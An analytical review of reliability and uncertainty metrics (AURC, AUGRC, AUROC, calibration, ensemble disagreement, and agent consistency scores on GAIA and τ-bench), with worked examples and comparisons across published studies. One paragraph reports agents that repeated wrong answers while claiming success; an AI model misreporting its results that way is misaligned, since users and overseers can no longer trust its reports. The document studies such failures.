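Traub and colleagues object mainly to the weight AURC gives to confident errors. In a test of 100 cases, an error in the most confident position adds 0.052 to the AURC, an error in position 50 adds 0.007, and an error in the last position adds 0.0001. A single error at the top adds so much because it makes the error rate 100% when the model keeps only its most confident case, 50% when it keeps two, and so on.

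As a result, AURC can favour a system that is worse in both accuracy and ranking. Traub and colleagues construct a case with 20 predictions. Here is a similar one:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 20 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| AURC | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.079 |

System 2 makes more errors and is slightly worse at ranking them, but its AURC is much better because its eight most confident answers are all correct.

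The same thing happened with real classifiers on CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues compared the DeepGamblers reservation score, which a network learns during training, with an uncertainty measure from Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but a worse AURC. Just four of its 446 errors, all among the most confident 27% of its answers, produced the sharp peaks in its error rate. The photographs behind these errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the network may have been right about some of them.

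AUGRC (the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve) changes one step. At each coverage, it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not by the number of accepted ones. An error at the top of a ranking of 100 then adds 0.010 and one in the middle about 0.005. The measure reduces to a formula in accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, for two test cases drawn at random, the model is wrong about both, or wrong about only one and more confident in the wrong answer. It always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. When scores were ranked by AUGRC instead of AURC, DeepGamblers rose from eighth to third of 13 on CIFAR-10, and the top three changed on five of the six image collections.

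AUGRC still combines accuracy with ranking. In the table of three models, the model with 1% errors and uninformative confidence again does better than the perfect ranker, with an AUGRC of 0.005 compared with 0.045. Traub and colleagues intend this because they want to measure how often errors go undetected.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) defends the heavy weight that excess AURC puts on confident errors. It tests programs that detect malicious Android apps and pass doubtful cases to analysts. It keeps excess AURC as its main measure because a confident error stays among the accepted cases at almost any threshold. The study acknowledges that excess AURC depends on the error rate, and reports it next to F1, which combines missed malware with false alarms. Choosing excess AURC over AUGRC made little difference there, since the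 two ranked the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). At every labelling budget, different methods had the best F1 and the best excess AURC, so excess AURC added information beyond F1 despite its dependence on the error rate.

The better weighting depends on coverage. System 2 is better for someone who will act only on a model's few most confident answers, and System 1 is better for someone who will accept nearly all of them.

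Neither measure reflects how serious an error is if it treats every wrong answer alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC while one makes much more serious mistakes, and that AURC and a measure of utility can rank two systems in opposite orders. The proof covers any measure computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers. AUGRC can also use graded errors, but someone has to supply the grades.

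### AUROC and the choice of errors

AUROC compares a model's right answers with its wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each, so it doesn't include accuracy. But each model has its own right and wrong answers, so two models' AUROCs are effectively results from different tests.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right and has an AUROC of 0.80. After a change in its training, it also fails on ten cases it used to get right, and it gives these the lowest confidence of all. If the ten old errors are as hard to detect as before, the AUROC rises to 0.90, the average of 0.80 for the old errors and 1 for the new ones. The AUROC improves even though the model is worse, because the new errors are easy to detect. AUGRC, where higher is worse, correctly rises from 0.023 to 0.036.

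Jaeger and colleagues raise this problem because many confidence methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which errors there are to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that AUROC can encourage researchers to sacrifice accuracy, and recommends AURC for comparing different models. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) goes further and says that the AUROCs of different models can't be compared. It makes an exception for many tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs, where the right answer for each input is the same for every model.

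Galil and colleagues reply that the trade-off probably occurs only in artificial examples. Among their 523 ImageNet classifiers, the one with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy, and the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03. This is good evidence that high AUROC doesn't generally come with lower accuracy. Accuracy also barely helped predict AUROC across these models, so AUROC was not accuracy in another form. But even when the correlation is near zero, models can make different errors, and a comparison between two particular models can still mislead.

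The difficulty disappears when researchers compare several scores on one fixed model, because each score is then judged on how well it detects the same errors. Xiong and colleagues compared confidence and Jiang's trust score this way.

### AUC as a measure of trustworthiness

In *U-Trustworthy Models*, an AAAI conference paper, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) propose measuring trustworthiness itself by ranking quality, using AUC. Like the AUROC of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, their AUC measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, such as the sick from the healthy. It differs from the error-ranking AUROC used so far, which measures how well a model separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

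"U-Trustworthy Models" considers decisions with two options, in which the user acts if the score reaches a threshold. It calls a model U-trustworthy if, with the best threshold, no other model achieves a higher expected utility for any utility function in a given class. Its main theorem states that a model is U-trustworthy if it ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, because a user can move the threshold to correct for scores that are all too high or too low. The paper also proves that a model ranks cases in this order if and only if its AUC equals that of the best possible model.

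A simulation compared the best possible classifier with one that ranked cases in the same order but gave them the wrong probabilities. The two achieved similar maximum utility, but the miscalibrated one had the higher NetTrustScore. This is the kind of mistake one would expect from the score's formula.

They then trained three models to predict which American households own their homes.

| | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
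|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.785 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Brier score | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| Maximum utility | 0.744 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

The random forest scores best on AUC, logistic regression on accuracy and the Brier score, and nearest neighbours on the NetTrustScore. The random forest has the highest utility, so Vashistha and Farahi conclude that selecting by AUC gives the right model.

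But the utility in this table is the share of true positives plus the share of true negatives, which is accuracy. The last row differs from the accuracy row only because Vashistha and Farahi chose the best threshold for each model. AUC therefore predicted accuracy with a tuned threshold better than untuned accuracy did. This is useful, but measuring the tuned accuracy directly would be simpler. The random forest's utility is also only 0.005 higher than logistic regression's, and each figure has an uncertainty of 0.004. In further tests with unequal costs, the model chosen by AUC again did slightly better.

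The theorem also doesn't establish which of two imperfect models is better. Suppose ten of 100 patients are sick. One model ranks five of the sick patients first and the other five last, for an AUC of 0.5. Another ranks 20 healthy patients first, then all ten sick ones, for an AUC of 0.78. If treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the model with the lower AUC is better. A doctor using it can treat the top five patients and harm nobody, but no threshold on the other model gives a net benefit.

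Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge that their results cover only two-class problems and decisions made with a threshold, and do not apply where users need an unbiased estimate of risk. They also note that nobody knows the AUC of the best possible model on real data, so a user can't check whether a model has reached it. Their case against requiring calibration for trust is convincing within those limits, but their case for AUC as the general measure of trustworthiness is weaker.

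### One number or several?

Much of this dispute is about what the score is for. Jaeger and colleagues want to choose the system that lets the fewest errors through. Accuracy then belongs in the score, because preventing an error is at least as good as detecting it. A confidence method that makes the classifier less accurate should score lower for it, and a combined measure lowers its score automatically.

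Jaeger and colleagues also say that a combined score weights accuracy and ranking naturally. That is more doubtful, because the formula sets the weighting regardless of the user's needs. At an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.9, one point of accuracy changes AUGRC as much as two points of AUROC. At an accuracy of 99% and the same AUROC, it changes AUGRC as much as eleven. A hospital that will always send 20% of its scans to a radiologist doesn't need a score averaged over all thresholds. It can compare models by their error rates on the other 80%. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend fixed thresholds for evaluating particular applications.

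To show that a trust score complements accuracy, researchers need to report accuracy separately from the score's other parts. If models with a higher NetTrustScore failed less often in a new hospital, their higher accuracy might be the whole explanation. Scores for agents that include the rate of completed tasks have the same problem. Reporting the parts loses no information, because accuracy and the mean confidences in right and wrong answers determine the NetTrustScore (with cases weighted equally), and accuracy and AUROC determine AUGRC. Researchers can then test whether the other parts predict failures among models with the same accuracy, although even those models may be wrong about different cases.

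## Does the extra information remain when accuracy is held fixed?

One way to hold accuracy fixed is to test many models and compare those that are about equally accurate. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers in 2023, enough to make this comparison. The classifiers differed widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy hardly predicted these differences. But another study from the same year found that a small change to the confidence formula removes most of the differences between equally accurate classifiers.

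### The spread among 523 classifiers

The AUROC of the classifiers' softmax confidence ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. AUROC and calibration error both had almost no correlation with accuracy.

These overall correlations combine families of networks in which the relation is positive with families in which it is negative. A positive correlation in the table means that the more accurate networks in a family also tended to have better ranking or calibration. The ViT row covers the group of vision transformers that did best in the study.

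| Family | Number of models | Accuracy and ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (best group) | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| RegNetY | 12 | −0.03 | −0.98 |

More accurate XCiT networks were better calibrated but worse at ranking their errors. Among the distilled versions, which had learned partly by imitating another network, the more accurate ones were better at ranking their errors. So accuracy is often closely related to reliability within a family of networks, but the relation disappears when all families are pooled.

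The differences matter most to a user with a strict accuracy requirement. Galil and colleagues measured each classifier's coverage, the share of images it could label with 99% accuracy if it rejected the rest. The best vision transformer reached 47% coverage, and no other kind of classifier exceeded 30%. Vision transformers that matched other networks' coverage had lower overall accuracy, so choosing by overall accuracy alone would have been a mistake.

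Distillation improved AUROC and calibration more than any other training method in the study. The researchers compared pairs of networks that differed only in distillation, and it almost always raised the AUROC, even when the teacher network had a worse one. This is good evidence that distillation helps. But accuracy was not held fixed within the pairs, so the comparison is weaker evidence that distillation helps by more than its effect on accuracy would explain.

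### A different confidence formula

All these results use softmax confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, asked whether some other number computed from the same outputs would rank the answers better. They tested more than 20 formulas on 84 ImageNet classifiers, including several that Galil and colleagues had singled out. The best one works on the raw outputs, before the conversion to probabilities:

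1. Subtract the mean of the image's outputs from each of them.
2. Compute the p-norm of the results, (|z₁|^p + |z₂|^p + … + |z_C|^p)^(1/p), where C is the number of classes.
3. Divide the largest result by this norm. The quotient is the new confidence.

The user chooses p by trying a few small whole numbers on labelled images held out of training, and keeps the one that gives the lowest AURC. If none improves on softmax confidence, the user keeps softmax. The predicted class is always the one with the largest output, so the accuracy stays the same.

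To see why this can help, suppose a network has 1,000 outputs, one for each class. For one image, the largest output is 7, the second largest is 1 and the rest are 0. For another, the largest is 10, the second largest is 9 and the rest are 0. The top class has a clear lead for the first image but is nearly tied for the second.

| | Clear lead (7, 1, 0, 0, …) | Near tie (10, 9, 0, 0, …) |
|---|---|---|
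| Softmax confidence | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Rescaled, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Softmax with a temperature of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Softmax ranks the near tie above the clear case because, in the clear case, the 998 irrelevant classes each get a tiny probability but together get almost half of the total. Raising the outputs to the fifth power makes the small ones negligible, so the confidence depends almost entirely on the few largest. A low temperature has a similar effect.

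Cattelan and Silva measured ranking with a normalized AURC. It divides a classifier's excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 at any accuracy.

The rescaling improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which had the worst AUROC in Galil and colleagues' study, improved the most. Its normalized AURC fell from 0.440 to 0.169, and its AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.874. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, already had an AUROC of 0.866, and no formula noticeably improved it.

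The rescaling changes the comparison between EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. With softmax confidence, EfficientNet-V2-XL can't reach 98% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM reaches it by keeping 36.2% of the images. After the rescaling, EfficientNet-V2-XL reaches it by keeping 55.3%. A user who chose ViT-B/32-SAM for its better confidence, despite its lower overall accuracy, could have had higher overall accuracy and higher coverage at 98% by using EfficientNet-V2-XL and changing its confidence formula.

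### What remains at equal accuracy

Cattelan and Silva conclude that after the rescaling, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determines how well it does at selective classification. They base this on the rank correlation across the 84 classifiers between accuracy and AURC, which becomes extremely close to 1.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because AURC depends on accuracy by construction. With accuracies ranging from 57% to 89%, the classifiers' AURC would follow accuracy closely even if equally accurate classifiers differed somewhat in how well they ranked their predictions. A stricter test is to compare the normalized AURC of classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. The last column in this table uses a version of the method that applies softmax, with its own temperature, to the rescaled outputs.

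| Classifier | Accuracy | Normalized AURC, softmax | Normalized AURC, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-1.6GF | 79.7% | 0.328 | 0.175 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.8% | 0.220 | 0.175 |
| ViT-B/16-SAM | 80.2% | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| DenseNet-201 | 76.9% | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| ViT-L/32 | 77.0% | 0.245 | 0.167 |

RegNetX-1.6GF and EfficientNet-B1 differed by 0.108 with softmax but don't differ after the rescaling, so their gap came from a fixable defect. The gap between RegNetX-1.6GF and ViT-B/16-SAM shrinks from 0.170 to 0.019. If both models were right on 80% of the images, their error rates, averaged over all levels of coverage, would differ by about 3 percentage points with the original gap and about 0.3 with the remaining one. At this level of accuracy, the remaining gap affects AURC about as much as one percentage point of accuracy does, and the original gap about as much as eight.

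In the other pair, softmax confidence separates errors from correct predictions better for DenseNet-201 than for ViT-L/32, but the order reverses after the rescaling. A trust score based on softmax would therefore favour DenseNet-201, even though ViT-L/32 would be the better choice for anyone willing to label a few hundred images. Cattelan and Silva found that fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p for the rescaling on ImageNet.

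The differences that Galil and colleagues measured were real for anyone using the classifiers as supplied, but most of them came from how softmax turns the outputs into a single number. The outputs already contained better information about which answers were wrong. Classifiers should therefore be compared after this kind of tuning, as Cattelan and Silva recommend. The small differences that remain are more likely to reflect information that accuracy leaves out.

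The choice of confidence formula can also distort comparisons between methods. Galil and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout lowered the AUROC of all 11 networks they tried it on, while changing accuracy by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But they scored the ordinary networks by softmax confidence and the dropout versions by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. For VGG16, dropout with entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.017. Cattelan and Silva found that switching the same network from softmax confidence to entropy, without dropout, lowered it by 0.011. More than half of the loss may therefore come from the formula, which would help explain why Jaeger and colleagues found a slight gain from dropout when they kept softmax confidence.

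### Where the defect comes from

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that improved with the rescaling tended to be underconfident, although they had expected it to help overconfident ones. Networks whose confidence was often very close to 1 already ranked their errors well.

Galil and colleagues' results with temperature scaling fit this. Ranking tended to improve in networks when the method chose a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, and to get worse when it chose one above 1. Rounding is unlikely to explain the improvements, because raising confidence rounds more probabilities to exactly 1 and creates more ties.

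The suspected cause is training with softened labels, as in label smoothing and mixup. Galil and colleagues' table of settings for seven ways of training vision transformers gives this some support. Three of the methods produced excellent confidence. The other four did not, and they were the only ones that used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. But all three successful methods used label smoothing, so it can't be enough to worsen the ranking by itself.

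Galil and colleagues consider it unlikely that advanced image alterations explain the gap, because the successful methods mostly didn't use them. This shows that a network can rank well without such alterations, but they could still hurt ranking. The only possible cause the paper still considers is batch size, the number of images processed in each training step, which was larger in all three successful methods. The comparison covers only seven methods, and they differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap.

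### Calibration and changed images

The rescaling doesn't fix calibration. The average expected calibration error was 13.1% with plain softmax and 10.8% with the version of the rescaling that produces probabilities. Ordinary temperature scaling cut the error to 3.0% but improved the ranking much less. A user who needs both good ranking and good calibration can compute two numbers from the same outputs, one to decide which cases to pass on and one to estimate the chance of an error.

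The gains in ranking carried over to changed images, although the researchers chose p using only ordinary ones. They tested a ResNet-50 that was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images and 69.8% accurate on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of similar photographs. By declining to classify doubtful images, the model could get back to 80.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2 while still classifying 76.2% of the images with softmax confidence and 78.7% with rescaled confidence. On images with the second of five levels of artificial damage, it could classify 52.3% and 58.6%, respectively, at the same accuracy.

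Every classifier's confidence scores ranked its errors less well on ImageNetV2 than on ordinary images, but the decline was about as large as its drop in accuracy would predict. For these networks, the shift didn't seem to make confidence worse beyond its effect on accuracy.

### Effective robustness

Pairs of equally accurate models aren't always available. Another way to hold accuracy fixed is to compare each model with the trend across models. Baek and colleagues found that plotting models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives a straight line. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on shifted data lies above that line.

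On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the line for true accuracies predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the familiar images will have 87.9% accuracy on the new ones. Such a model would have an effective robustness of 2.1 points if it scored 90% on the new images and zero if it scored 87.9%, even if 87.9% was higher than the score of every model that was less accurate on the familiar images.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) credit this idea to Taori and colleagues and apply it to deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several networks, which are trained separately and usually share the same design. Earlier research had found that ensembles stayed more accurate and better calibrated than single networks on shifted data. Researchers attributed this to the variety of the members' predictions, which a single network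 doesn't have.

To draw the lines for single networks, Abe and colleagues used 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They then trained five copies each of ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, and combined four copies at a time into ensembles. The main shifted data were CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2. They compared ensembles with single networks on four measures:

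- **Accuracy.** The ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. The coefficients of separate lines fitted to the two groups differed by at most 1%.
- **Likelihood.** This measure uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The relation was less straight, but ensembles and single networks were indistinguishable.
- **Brier score.** Ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks with the same score on familiar data.
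- **Calibration.** The usual calibration error on familiar data barely predicted the error on shifted data, so there was no line to compare with. Using squared gaps between confidence and accuracy instead gave a clear line for CIFAR-10, and again the ensembles followed it.

The ImageNet networks fell into two groups on the squared calibration measure. Some designs were much worse calibrated on the shifted images than others that were equally well calibrated on familiar ones. Ensembles showed the same pattern. Calibration on familiar images therefore isn't enough to predict calibration after a shift, as D'Amour and colleagues also found with the eye-disease models.

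Also, only the first of the four comparisons compares models with equal accuracy on familiar data. The others compare models with equal likelihood, Brier score or calibration on that data. Together, they show that ensembles have no special advantage on shifted data, but not that accuracy alone determines calibration there.

In a direct comparison, one larger network, WideResNet-18-4, also provided much the same benefit as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

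### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a possible trust score, since one might expect them to disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. By this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement, defined as the variance of their probabilities summed over the classes.

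Suppose one member of an ensemble gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each class 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so its uncertainty is 0.42. The disagreement between the members is 0.42 minus 0.34, or 0.08.

The members disagreed more on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same in both. The differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little to the members' own uncertainty as a way to recognize shifted data. The test doesn't measure whether disagreement helps to find wrong answers among images of the same kind.

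Ensembles are still useful because they do better than their individual members on both familiar and shifted data, and combining existing networks may be easier than training a larger one. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusions to neural networks, so the results may not apply to methods such as random forests.

### One capability score for many benchmarks

For language models, no single test set has the role that ImageNet has for image classifiers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, therefore combined many benchmarks into one measure of general ability and asked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Their title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety. The method has three steps:

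1. Test each model on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescale the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models. Its value for a model is that model's capability score.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark over all the models, with scores arranged so that higher means safer.

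Across 26 chat models, this one component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in scores on the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had a capability score of 4.85, compared with −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a much smaller model. All of these models are now long outdated.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 short conversations, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capability score. For Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the correlation was 62.1%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure MT-Bench is hardly more distinct from a capability test than those tests are from each other. MT-Bench also had a correlation of 79.8% with the amount of computing used in training.

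Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. But with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%, even if the models were independent. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark is good. A score made of random numbers would have a low correlation with accuracy too. Their capability score for image models is ImageNet accuracy, so AUROC and calibration error in Galil and colleagues' study would both count as distinct from capability. But the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was low partly because softmax confidence worked badly in some accurate networks. After the rescaling, more accurate classifiers clearly tended to rank their errors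 better. Opposite relations within different model families had also helped to bring the overall correlation close to zero.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark adds nothing, either. MT-Bench's correlation of 78.7% leaves about 38% of the variance in the models' ranks unexplained (1 − 0.787²), though some of that is probably noise. The correlation is also high partly because the models differ so much in ability. Llama-3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Falcon 40B Instruct have capability scores of 1.10, 0.72 and 0.54, which are close together on a scale that runs from about −8 to 5. A safety benchmark could correlate closely with capability over the whole range and still predict which of these three will fail.

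## What do reliability measures add for language models and agents?

The scores discussed so far mostly come from one answer to each question. An agent can attempt the same task several times, and anyone who lets it issue refunds or edit files needs to know whether it will succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure this and eleven other properties in "Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability". They describe all twelve measures as independent of raw accuracy, but some are more independent of it than others.

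### Twelve measures

The researchers take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and define two to four measures for each.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs |
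| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| | Error ranking | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence |
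| | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the mean of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, and the predictability score uses only the Brier measure. The overall score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

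Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two test sets. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. The researchers used 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier work had checked for errors.

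Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero wherever the model allowed it. Further runs introduced tool failures, format changes and reworded instructions. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

### Would the agent succeed again?

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then (2p − 1)² is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is the average of this value over all tasks.

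Two agents can have the same 60% accuracy on the same 100 tasks but differ in how consistently they solve each one. If the first always solves the same 60 and fails the other 40, its outcome consistency is 1. If the second has a 60% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A user can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person, but can't do this with the second, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

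The researchers corrected this measure after their first preprint, according to their public table of results, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The original formula divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that task's success rate. When each run can only pass or fail, the success rate determines the variance, so this ratio was 1 for any task with mixed results. An adjustment for small samples then raised it to 1.25. The score was one minus the ratio, and the program replaced negative scores with 0, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs got 0 for that task. The corrected formula divides the variance by the largest value possible at any success rate, which gives the same agent 0.36.

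The correction weakens the claim of independence. The paper's appendix still describes outcome consistency as normalized at a given accuracy level, but the new formula doesn't do this. At an accuracy of a, the lowest possible score is (2a − 1)², which an agent gets if it has the same chance of success on every task.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 13% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
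| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Very weak agents can score as high on outcome consistency as very strong ones. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents answers only 12.9% of the questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest because it nearly always fails. Some models were also more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because the models consistently fail the harder ones.

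Five runs are also too few to measure low consistency accurately. If the true value is C, the expected estimate is C + (1 − C)/5, because a few runs can agree by chance. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, and one with a 50% chance would score 0.20 instead of 0.

Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a real case close to the 60% example. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, or about 0.74 after allowing for the effect of five runs. It was much closer to the agent that always solves the same tasks than to the one with the same chance of success on every task. The consistency formula implies that GPT-5.2 solved roughly six to eight of the 26 tasks in some runs but not in others.

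Results on GAIA were often much less consistent. GPT-5.5, a later model, answered correctly 62.8% of the time but had an outcome consistency of only 0.60. That score implies that it was right on some runs and wrong on others for between 41% and 63% of the questions, so for around half of GAIA, a user could not tell from one run whether to expect a correct answer from GPT-5.5.

Consistent failure can also be a problem. The data company Toloka reports in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that agents in its own tests of business tasks tended to repeat the same wrong answer on a retry and still report success. Outcome consistency gives such failures the highest score. The measure shows whether a user can learn an agent's limits from experience, but that only helps if somebody checks the results.

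### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

The next table compares GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) with GPT-5.5. The figures come from the GAIA page, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
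| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while outcome consistency hardly changed. The lowest possible consistency scores at these two accuracies are 0.11 and 0.07, so both models could have scored almost anywhere in the range, and the lack of progress isn't a result of how the score is calculated. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have expected GPT-5.5 to be much more consistent across runs.

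The researchers write that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. In the table, GPT-5.5's overall reliability is 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2's, so they are presumably comparing it with the extended-reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which they tested separately.

Another pair of agents had nearly the same accuracy on GAIA, 33.2% for GPT-5.2 and 34.4% for the other agent, and both had an outcome consistency of 0.58. When tools sometimes failed, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its normal accuracy, while the other agent kept all of it. But GPT-5.2 had better calibration, 0.81 compared with 0.66. Accuracy alone doesn't show either difference, and which agent is better depends on whether a user cares more about handling tool failures or about calibration.

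The consistency measures also cover how agents reach their results. Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar types of action in each run but vary the order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for types of action on GAIA and 0.53 for their order, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. If one run consists of a search, a page read and a calculation, and another adds a second search at the start, the score is about 0.98 for types of action and 0.75 for order, even though the agent did everything in the same order. Some of the gap therefore comes from extra or missing steps.

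GPT-5.5's use of resources also varied, typically by about 49% of the mean on GAIA and 17% on τ-bench. These percentages are derived from its resource scores of 0.61 and 0.84, since the score is an exponential function of the average relative variation.

### Calibration that rises with accuracy

The study's more encouraging findings include a noticeable improvement in calibration in recent models. However, an overconfident agent's calibration can improve simply because its accuracy does. If the agent's confidence is too high at every level, its calibration error equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Ten more points of accuracy then raise its calibration score by 0.10, even if its reported confidence stays the same.

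Higher accuracy may explain most of the improvement in calibration between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all agents. Accuracy rose by 19 points and the calibration score by 16. If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was about 0.88 and 0.91 respectively, so GPT-5.5 was no less confident than GPT-5.2 but was right more often. The rise in AUROC from 0.57 to 0.72 is better evidence that its confidence had become more informative.

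The predictability score has the same problem because it is a Brier score, which includes accuracy, as the three-part split showed. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, has the lowest AUROC of the 15, at 0.57. Its calibration score of 0.79 and predictability score of 0.80 are about what an agent would get by reporting nearly full confidence every time. GPT-5.2 ties for the highest AUROC, at 0.80, so its confidence would be more useful to someone deciding which answers to check, but its predictability score is slightly lower, at 0.78.

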